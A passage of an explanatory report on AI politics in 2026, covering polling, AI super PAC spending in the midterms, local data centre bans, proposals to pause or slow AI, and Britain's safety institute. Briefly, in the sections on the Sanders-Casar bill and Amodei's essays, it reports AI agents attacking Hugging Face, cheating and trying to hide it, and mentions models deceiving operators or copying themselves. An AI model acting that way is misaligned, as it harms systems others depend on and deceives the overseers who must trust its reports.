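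Suppose 62 per cent of voters support an AI bill and 25 per cent oppose it, as in the joint SB 1047 poll. If one supporter in 100 and one opponent in 20 would change their vote over the bill, a politician would lose 0.62 per cent of the electorate by blocking it and 1.25 per cent by passing it. Blocking the bill would then be safer despite being less popular, even before counting campaign money.

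Voters also give neither party much reason to compete on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Although 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, they may still vote based on the economy.

Voters also disagree on who should write the rules. The Fox News poll from December found them almost evenly split among the technology industry (28 per cent), state governments (26 per cent) and Congress (24 per cent). The answers here also depend on wording. The Chamber's SB 1047 poll found that Californians preferred federal policy to state policy by 51 per cent to 25. In the joint poll, which specified that Congress had not acted, 47 per cent wanted California to take the lead and 34 per cent wanted to leave AI to the federal government.

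Opinion is clearer on overriding state laws. In AIPI's June survey, only 16 per cent would bar states from regulating AI, while 50 per cent would let states regulate it until Congress passed a law and 20 per cent would let them do so without that condition. A member of Congress who supports an override in exchange for federal rules can therefore claim to side with the largest group, as can a state legislator who refuses to wait for Congress.

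## The 2026 midterms: AI campaign money and data centre votes

Few voters ranked AI among their main concerns in 2026, but AI investors and companies spent heavily on that year's congressional elections. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. On election day, 3 November, dozens of communities also voted directly on whether to restrict data centres, and almost all chose to do so. These votes are the clearest success for restriction so far, while the congressional results are much harder to interpret.

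### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light federal rules that override state laws. Its leaders present rapid development as crucial to the race with China, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Other supporters include the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

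The network has a Democratic arm called Think Big, a Republican arm called American Mission and a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Citation Needed, a newsletter by the technology writer Molly White, notes that the AI network's founders copied the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, and share a strategist with it. Fairshake raises a very large sum, spends it against candidates who favour strict rules, and rewards allies in both parties. Politicians who have never faced one of its advertisements may still avoid provoking it.

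Public First started a few months later as a counterweight and wants stronger safeguards. It also has an arm for each party. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). The next month it announced a $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026).

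*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave to the nonprofit on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. The condition probably matters less than it seems to, because a gift for the group's policy work frees other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million of his own money.

Adam Kovacevich, who founded the trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for AI laws, and that without that support none of this would necessarily have happened (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). The dates fit his account only loosely. Before Leading the Future launched, Anthropic had tentatively supported SB 1047 in 2024 and opposed the federal freeze on state laws in 2025, but it endorsed SB 53 two weeks after the launch.

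### Why the published totals differ

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). This total covers what the committees told the Federal Election Commission they had spent for or against candidates by 3 November, including in primaries. It leaves out state races, such as the one for governor of Florida, where Leading the Future funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds, according to *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026). Bloomberg's higher total of $110 million may include state races or money that groups had raised but not spent.

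*AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026), citing White's tracker, reported that as of August AI committees had raised $107 million but spent only $55.5 million on federal races. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a total higher than $107 million because it counts what AI companies and their leaders gave to nonprofits as well as to super PACs.

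| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $55.5 million | Chenoweth, August | AI committees' spending on federal races so far |
| $79 million | White, 3 November | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats |
| $107 million | Chenoweth, August | Money AI committees had raised |
| Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center, September | Gifts from AI companies and donors to super PACs and nonprofits |
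| $250 million | White, 3 November | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |

Adding up the receipts of individual committees can also count the same money twice. Leading the Future moved $20 million to its own two arms in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Of the $79 million, $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. More than a quarter of the total went to a single Democratic primary, where one network supported a candidate and the other attacked him, so the split does not show that the industry preferred Democrats.

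### The New York primary

Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th District. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Rogelberg's higher figure of $19 million for pro-Bores spending includes other groups that favour AI regulation. In the June primary Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 per cent of the vote.

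Bores and Lasher had roughly equal outside help, even though Public First greatly outspent Leading the Future. Bores had $15 million behind him, while about $18 million worked in Lasher's favour, including the attacks on Bores and $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Observers had also expected Lasher to win, so the result does not show that $15 million cannot win a seat for a supporter of AI regulation.

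Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks had backfired. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him to within a few thousand votes of winning. This is plausible, since attacks from a rich group can help a candidate raise money and attract reporters. But Public First's advertising could also explain the rise. Polls taken after the attacks began but before Public First started spending would help to separate the two explanations.

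The result changed less for AI policy than one might expect from the spending. Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, and he did, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Bores's defeat may still matter, because a legislator who writes AI bills and persuades colleagues to support them does more than one who only votes for them. Bores had already done this in New York, and Lasher would have to learn to do it in Washington. Kovacevich also thinks Leading the Future wanted to show other politicians that promoting AI regulation without the industry's input would make them a target, while Public First wanted to show them that they would have support. State legislators could reasonably have drawn either lesson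 from the race.

### Winning where the result was never in doubt

By early summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported in the primaries had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. This record alone doesn't show that the committee changed any results, because it may have supported candidates who were going to win anyway.

Fairshake's results show how large the distortion can be. Its spokesman claimed 86 wins in 93 races, or 92 per cent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, little more than half. About half of its $154.5 million went to support candidates who lost.

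The AI committees also avoided risk after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

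Altman's remark may be right about elections but wrong about Congress. A member in a safe seat doesn't need a super PAC's help to win, but may remember that help when voting on a bill to override state AI laws. White describes such spending as a way to buy or reward loyalty. Researchers could test whether it worked by comparing the AI votes of members who received this support with those of similar members who did not. The next Congress will provide the first good opportunity to do so.

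Many of the advertisements did not mention AI, as The Texas Tribune (2026) found in the Texas primaries. Election results after such campaigns are therefore not much evidence of what voters think about AI.

### South Carolina in a Democratic wave

Leading the Future entered only one competitive general election contest, South Carolina's Senate race, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. White gives a lower figure of nearly $4.1 million, which includes the primary runoff. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline," won the race.

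Andrews evidently thought data centres were a good line of attack, but she might have won without it. Democrats took control of both houses of Congress. They flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). They even won a Senate seat in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000, for the first time since 1932.

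The table lists some of the close races in which AI groups spent money, taken from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that promotes AI, and Guardrails Alliance is a group of workers and activists who want stronger rules.

| Race | AI groups' spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| **South Carolina Senate** | Nearly $4.1 million for Graham (Republican) | Annie Andrews, Democrat |
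| **Michigan Senate** | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Abdul El-Sayed, Democrat |
| **Maine Senate** | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Troy Jackson, Democrat |
| **Alabama District 2** | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Shomari Figures, Democrat |
| **Colorado District 8** | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Manny Rutinel, Democrat |
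| **North Carolina District 1** | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Don Davis, Democrat |
| **Nebraska Senate** | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Pete Ricketts, Republican |

A candidate's party predicts these results better than AI policy does. Democrats won six of the seven races, and Public First's candidate lost in Alabama, as Leading the Future's did in South Carolina. Public First had an advantage in a year of Democratic wins because it mostly backed Democrats. By July, about three-quarters of its spending had gone to support them, according to Citation Needed's tracker.

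A fairer test would compare Graham's margin with the margins of other Republicans in similar states who received no AI money and faced no attacks over data centres. If she did noticeably worse, AI probably hurt her. Successes on the other side need a similar comparison. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #85* that Tomorrow Together, a committee that favours AI and data centre regulation, won all six races it entered. That record means little unless we know how safe the six seats were and which party had the advantage in them.

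Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. Hashim, who wants strong AI legislation, thinks AI did not decide most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. In one poll that Hiscott and Hendrycks cite, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more said the same of government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. People can call every issue on a list a major factor, so the figure probably exaggerates AI's importance.

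Earlier in the year, the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39, according to Rogelberg. The issue may well have helped some Democrats in close races, but the wave would have been large without it.

### Data centres on the ballot

The local measures are better evidence because voters were deciding on data centres rather than choosing between parties. Of the 41 measures in 10 states, voters went against the projects in 40. The measures were far more successful at winning restrictions than the bills in Sacramento, Albany and Washington.

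Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned data centres outright, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Illinois had seven. Some of its communities supported a moratorium (a temporary ban) on large data centres, and others supported restrictions. Some of the Illinois questions were only advisory, so not all of the 40 results against data centres were binding bans.

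Voters worried about noise and about how much electricity, water and land the data centres use. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds power bills and local control to these concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had campaigned against for years. Supporters pointed to jobs, investment and property tax revenue, but these benefits evidently did not persuade most voters.

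Tax breaks were another grievance. According to research cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres may cost the state about $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters blamed the same people for closing schools and "giving billions to data centers". James Talarico, who wanted to end the exemption, won the state's Senate race.

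Hardly any of these reasons concern the dangers of advanced AI. A ban on data centres also applies equally to a building for training frontier models and one for storing hospital records. So although the measures restrict AI development, they are not evidence that voters would support a rule on releasing dangerous models.

The result does fit the prediction from Wilson's grid that limits on data centres would do better than other restrictions, because neighbours have a strong reason to organise. A local ballot also gives companies fewer chances to weaken a proposal. Amendments removed much of SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed the bill, but committees can't rewrite a question once it is on the ballot, and the measure doesn't need a governor's signature.

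However, the score of 40 out of 41 has a weakness similar to that of the super PACs' win rates. Opponents are most likely to put a measure on the ballot where they already expect to win, so the places that voted are not a random sample of American towns. Still, opposition in Ohio seems to extend well beyond those places. In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres. Support for a statewide ban would probably fall once companies and building unions campaigned against it, but it would have to fall by more than 20 points to lose its majority.

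### Slowing AI or moving the construction

A town that bans data centres may only send the next one to a neighbouring county. Ohio already has more than 200 data centres, and the new bans do not close any. The 25-megawatt limit would exclude a modern training site. Meta planned its Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, for about a gigawatt, 40 times as much. But developers can choose from many places for a site that large, and bans in a few dozen towns are unlikely to limit that choice much.

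State moratoria could have a larger effect. Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship, had called on her predecessor to impose one until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. Hashim expects the new Democratic governors of Texas and Georgia to limit construction further. The day after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors to expect short-term moratoria that could affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion in American data centre capacity.

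The best available estimate of the possible effect is from Goldman Sachs, which said that moratoria might affect 45 per cent of the expansion for a short time. It did not predict that this share would never be built. Suppose companies plan to build 100 gigawatts, moratoria affect 45, and developers move 30 of those to other states or abroad. Only 15 gigawatts would then have to wait for the moratoria to end. The other 30 would also be late, because developers would need time to get land, permits and a grid connection for each new site.

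Even a real shortage of computing power might not slow the development of frontier models by the same amount. Companies use data centres both to train new models and to run existing ones for customers. In a shortage, a developer could keep its best chips for training by raising prices or limiting customers' use. It could not do this indefinitely, because it would lose revenue that pays for later models. Smaller developers that rent their computing power might suffer first.

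Companies could also meet many of the objections without building less, by paying for their own power stations, using less water and giving up tax breaks. Some opponents might accept such an offer, since support for local bans in the AI Policy Institute's June poll depended heavily on the alternative. If enough towns made similar deals, construction would become more expensive but could continue at close to its present pace. A statewide moratorium lasting years would be much harder to avoid. Texas would be the most informative place to see one tried, because so much construction is planned there.

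## Calls to pause, ban or slow AI, from the 2023 letter to the 2026 appeals

Local bans on data centres can slow AI only indirectly, by making computing power scarcer. Other campaigners want limits on AI development itself. They include scientists, two members of Congress and, since September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies. Some of their proposals concern superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at most kinds of mental work.

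| | What it would stop | How long | Who would enforce it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause letter, March 2023** | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The labs, or governments if the labs did not act | No leading lab paused |
| **Superintelligence statement, October 2025** | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Not specified | No national ban |
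| **Sanders-Casar bill, September 2026** | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | Permanently for superintelligence; until federal rules exist for the rest | A new federal department | Not law |
| **Amodei's essay, September 2026** | Nothing outright; it would limit how fast models improve | No fixed period | Outside evaluators, then companies and governments by agreement | A voluntary accord and one six-week delay, but no law |

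### The letter and the statement

The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. They wanted every lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Neither happened, and Musk launched his own AI company four months after the letter.

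Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks that a pause "made little sense" in 2023. He argues that the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment (making AI systems behave as their makers intend), and compares the exercise to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a reasonable objection to pausing for research. But the signatories also complained that unelected technology leaders were making decisions for everyone, and a pause might have given governments time to write rules.

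In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and others called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the key sentence. The prohibition would not have affected existing models, so in the short run it would have restricted companies less than the 2023 letter's proposal. It could also have lasted for decades, because the sentence does not say who would decide that scientists agreed. The statement was easy to sign because it committed nobody to a particular law.

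### What the Sanders-Casar bill would ban

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a law called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced it on 3 September 2026, less than two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and released the details on 23 September.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before releasing a model, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face what Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar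 to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* calls the "corporate death penalty", a common term for dissolving a company.

The ban may be much broader than its name suggests. The official summary, Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A court could find that some models already on sale do that. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or to help design a biological weapon. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating in July, so a strict reading might also outlaw the model behind them. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but its wording is so broad that much would depend on how the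 new department interpreted it.

The sponsors argued that the bill would hold AI companies to their own promises. In 2025 both OpenAI and Meta said they would halt development if they could not make a model safe, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

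### Amodei's case for going slower

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between the bill's announcement and its release. He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which had convinced him that more capable agents with similar flaws could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

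Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the same kind of access as employees to check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. The easiest agreement would ban uses such as making biological weapons, a harder one would require tests before release, and one limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement would be harder still, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

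Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His plan is much milder than the 2023 letter, but it may be harder to verify. An evaluator can see whether a company has stopped a training run, but can only tell whether it has slowed down by estimating how fast it would have gone otherwise.

Employees of the leading labs had already signed an open letter asking for the ability to slow down if necessary. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz distinguishes having that ability from using it. Until the Hugging Face attack, he opposed forcing labs to slow down, because the tools for doing so were poor and it was too early. He preferred to move resources into safety work, which he thought would benefit the labs themselves.

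### The reaction in September

The essay appeared at the end of a week in which Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning about AI. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei within hours and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz noted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) that Musk also had a business interest in Anthropic, which rents a lot of data centre capacity from him. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder, also backed the general direction.

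On the same day, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that could block unsafe models. This was a large change from 2024, when the company asked California to remove from SB 1047 most enforcement that would apply before harm occurred.

ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, and that other executives disliked the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

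President Trump was hostile to any outside control of AI. In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described superintelligence as a race that America was winning. Yet he hosted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the same week, and the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. On 29 September the leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The administration had therefore accepted some of what Amodei wanted, but only as voluntary measures.

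*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) still found no new laws and no real enforcement at the end of November, eleven weeks after the essay. When Amodei published a second essay, David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture". He had made the same charge against Anthropic a year earlier.

### Three appeals on ChatGPT's anniversary

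On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits on AI within hours of each other.

The most specific appeal was Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. A developer would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. The government could also block the training or release of a model if its safety had not kept pace with its capabilities.

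In the fight over preemption, Amodei wants states to stay free to go further than federal law in most areas, according to a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He also opposes any weakening of companies' existing liability for harm.

OpenAI's appeal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Labs would agree on these limits and need adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). To measure progress, Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thought this was "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no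 limits". His criticism has some merit, because OpenAI wants the limits to "evolve", and a limit that rises whenever the companies are ready to exceed it would not restrain them. To restrain them, a limit would need a fixed threshold, or someone outside the companies to decide when to raise it.

Hassabis offered the least detail. He endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's proposal for a global pact under which humans must always control AI. Almost any government or company could sign such a pact without changing its plans.

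### What the companies have done so far

Anthropic has gone furthest. It postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It has moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others. It will also try the waiting period, but for 14 days instead of 60 to 90.

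Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of OpenAI, the delay would halve its lead. But the delay is less than a quarter as long as the pause the 2023 letter called for, and it applies to one company.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much difference the delay made. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time for later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could answer this if they have access to Anthropic's training schedules and can publish what they find.

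OpenAI said in August that it would slow the development of Astra, then its newest model, because of cybersecurity concerns. It has also put off selling shares to the public this year while it works on safety. Putting off the sale spares the company some pressure from new investors but does not itself slow any model. Altman said progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", since monitoring and safety checks are costly. Musk and Hassabis endorsed a slower pace in September without promising a delay of their own.

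### Why a company might want a rule but not stop alone

Early in 2026 Hassabis said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Amodei said much the same about slowing down. Olson's argument about collective action partly explains why they set these conditions. A company that slows down alone bears all the losses, while everyone shares any gain in safety. If its customers move to a faster rival, there may be hardly any gain.

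A company that cares only about safety could still keep developing AI while campaigning for a rule to slow it. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, imagined that Anthropic sees an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if it stays in the race, but only 60 per cent if it leaves. If a rule slowing every company would raise the chance to 90 per cent, Anthropic should campaign for the rule and stay in the race until it passes.

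This argument is weakened by the fact that every company can believe it is the careful one. It also assumes rivals would ignore Anthropic's example, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's idea of a "race to the top". He says when job candidates choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, other companies soon take an interest in that practice. Some of them might copy a delay for the same reason, although a delay is a far greater sacrifice than most safety practices. Mowshowitz points out that a leading company also draws others into racing towards superintelligence, so the safety practices they copy may not make up for the extra speed.

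Competition law gives companies another reason to want government involvement. American law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a pact to delay new models could look like such an agreement. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

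Competition law is a real problem for a private pact between companies, but it does not stop a company from delaying its own model. Altman said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption before working on safety. A law that set the same limit for everyone would remove most of the problem. It would also be safer than an exemption, which might let a few large companies coordinate on more than safety.

American law would not bind Chinese developers, however. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. If the lead is nine months and the law imposes a 90-day wait on two successive models, the waits could use up about six months of that lead. The loss would be smaller if developers used the waits for other work, or if Chinese companies also slowed down because they learn from American models. Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced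 chips. He also argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

Sanders and Casar would start the American pause before reaching any international agreement, but would direct the government to seek one. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to pausing first. Their objection is stronger against an open-ended pause than against a 90-day wait, because a long enough pause would eliminate any American lead.

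### Whose interests the appeals serve

David Karpf, who has written about technology executives' manifestos for years, thinks Amodei's concern and his self-interest cannot be reconciled. He noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay the sale. Anthropic completed the largest initial share sale on record on 19 November, raising $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). It announced 11 days later that it was delaying the training of its latest model.

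Karpf also rejected Amodei's comparison of METR with the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have influence because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. This was a good objection to the September plan. Amodei's November proposal would largely resolve it by legally requiring evaluators and testing, but only if Congress acts.

Sacks argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of these rules, but companies that make many small, specialised models cannot. AI safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, particularly if anyone can download and modify them. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 would address much of Sacks's complaint but exempt those models. Amodei's opposition to a broad override of state laws also counts somewhat against the charge of regulatory capture, because a company that wanted a federal law mainly to protect itself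 would probably ask for that override.

The stock market's reaction slightly supports the sceptics. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when trading opened after the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to do much damage. But rumours spread the same weekend that Anthropic's models had made a breakthrough in attacking encryption, which may also have moved the price.

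Some staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a bill that could put their employers out of business, which a desire for publicity doesn't explain well. VandeHei and Allen also cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. Some of Anthropic's critics want stricter limits than Amodei does. On the day the company's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement.

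### Does restriction fail because industry opposes it?

These appeals had produced no law by early December, even though most Americans already thought that AI was developing too fast. This suggests that the AI industry's opposition was not the only obstacle to restriction, since the appeals should otherwise have made a law much easier to pass.

Eleven weeks is a short time for Congress to pass a law, especially with an election in the middle. Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a day to say hello. The lack of a law by December is therefore weak evidence that company support makes no difference.

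The industry was also less united than the appeals suggest. Meta and prominent investors objected. Brockman, who signed OpenAI's appeal, had also helped to fund Leading the Future and its campaign for light federal rules. He may have changed his mind since giving the money, or he may see no conflict between light rules and the limits he described. Supporting a principle is much easier than lobbying for a particular bill. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", so his appeal does not help Sanders and Casar.

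Even if the whole industry had supported mandatory limits, President Trump opposed them and could have vetoed them, as Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in California. Trump's opposition may come partly from the industry, since his adviser David Sacks was a venture capitalist before he advised the White House. But Trump also wanted to stay ahead of China, a motive he would have had whichever companies lobbied him. Industry opposition may still defeat a restriction in many cases. Support from some of the largest developers was not enough to pass one quickly while Meta, prominent investors and the president objected.

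## Government safety institutes in Britain and the United States

In early December 2026, neither Britain nor the United States had a national law limiting how companies build frontier models, but both governments had funded public institutes since 2023 to test these models and study their risks. Britain allows an unusually direct comparison of safety funding and restriction, because its governments funded an institute while putting off a binding AI law.

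### Britain builds a testing team

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. In November, when Sunak hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute would test advanced models, research how to make them safer, and share what it learned with governments, companies and the public. The tests would cover misuse for weapons and cyberattacks, harms to society such as bias, the strength of companies' safeguards, and loss of control, such as a model deceiving its operators or copying itself.

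Ministers did not give the institute the powers that developers were most likely to oppose. It was "not a regulator", would not declare any model safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. It needed access to the companies' models to do its work. The leading developers had promised that access, but no law required them to provide it.

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived as chair in June 2023, the department employed one AI researcher, according to a progress report from the AI Safety Institute. Within a year the team had more than 30 technical researchers. The institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and its website lists more than 100 technical staff, access to leading models before their release, and priority use of public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion.

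The budget has been less impressive. DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and planned £60 million for each of the next four years, enough to "maintain current operations". The plan cut the budget by 9 per cent and then froze it, while AI was advancing quickly and there was more to test.

In October 2026 the British government added £120 million to the institute's funding, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It did not specify how many years the money would cover. If the institute spends it evenly over the three years from April 2027, its yearly budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million.

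The institute has also outlasted the government that created it. Sunak's ministers had promised to fund it for the rest of the decade if it could show that it still needed the money, a condition that would have made it easy for a later government to close it. Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election. Andy Burnham, who became Labour's second prime minister since the election in July 2026, also kept it and later credited Sunak with creating "a global asset".

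### Grants for alignment research

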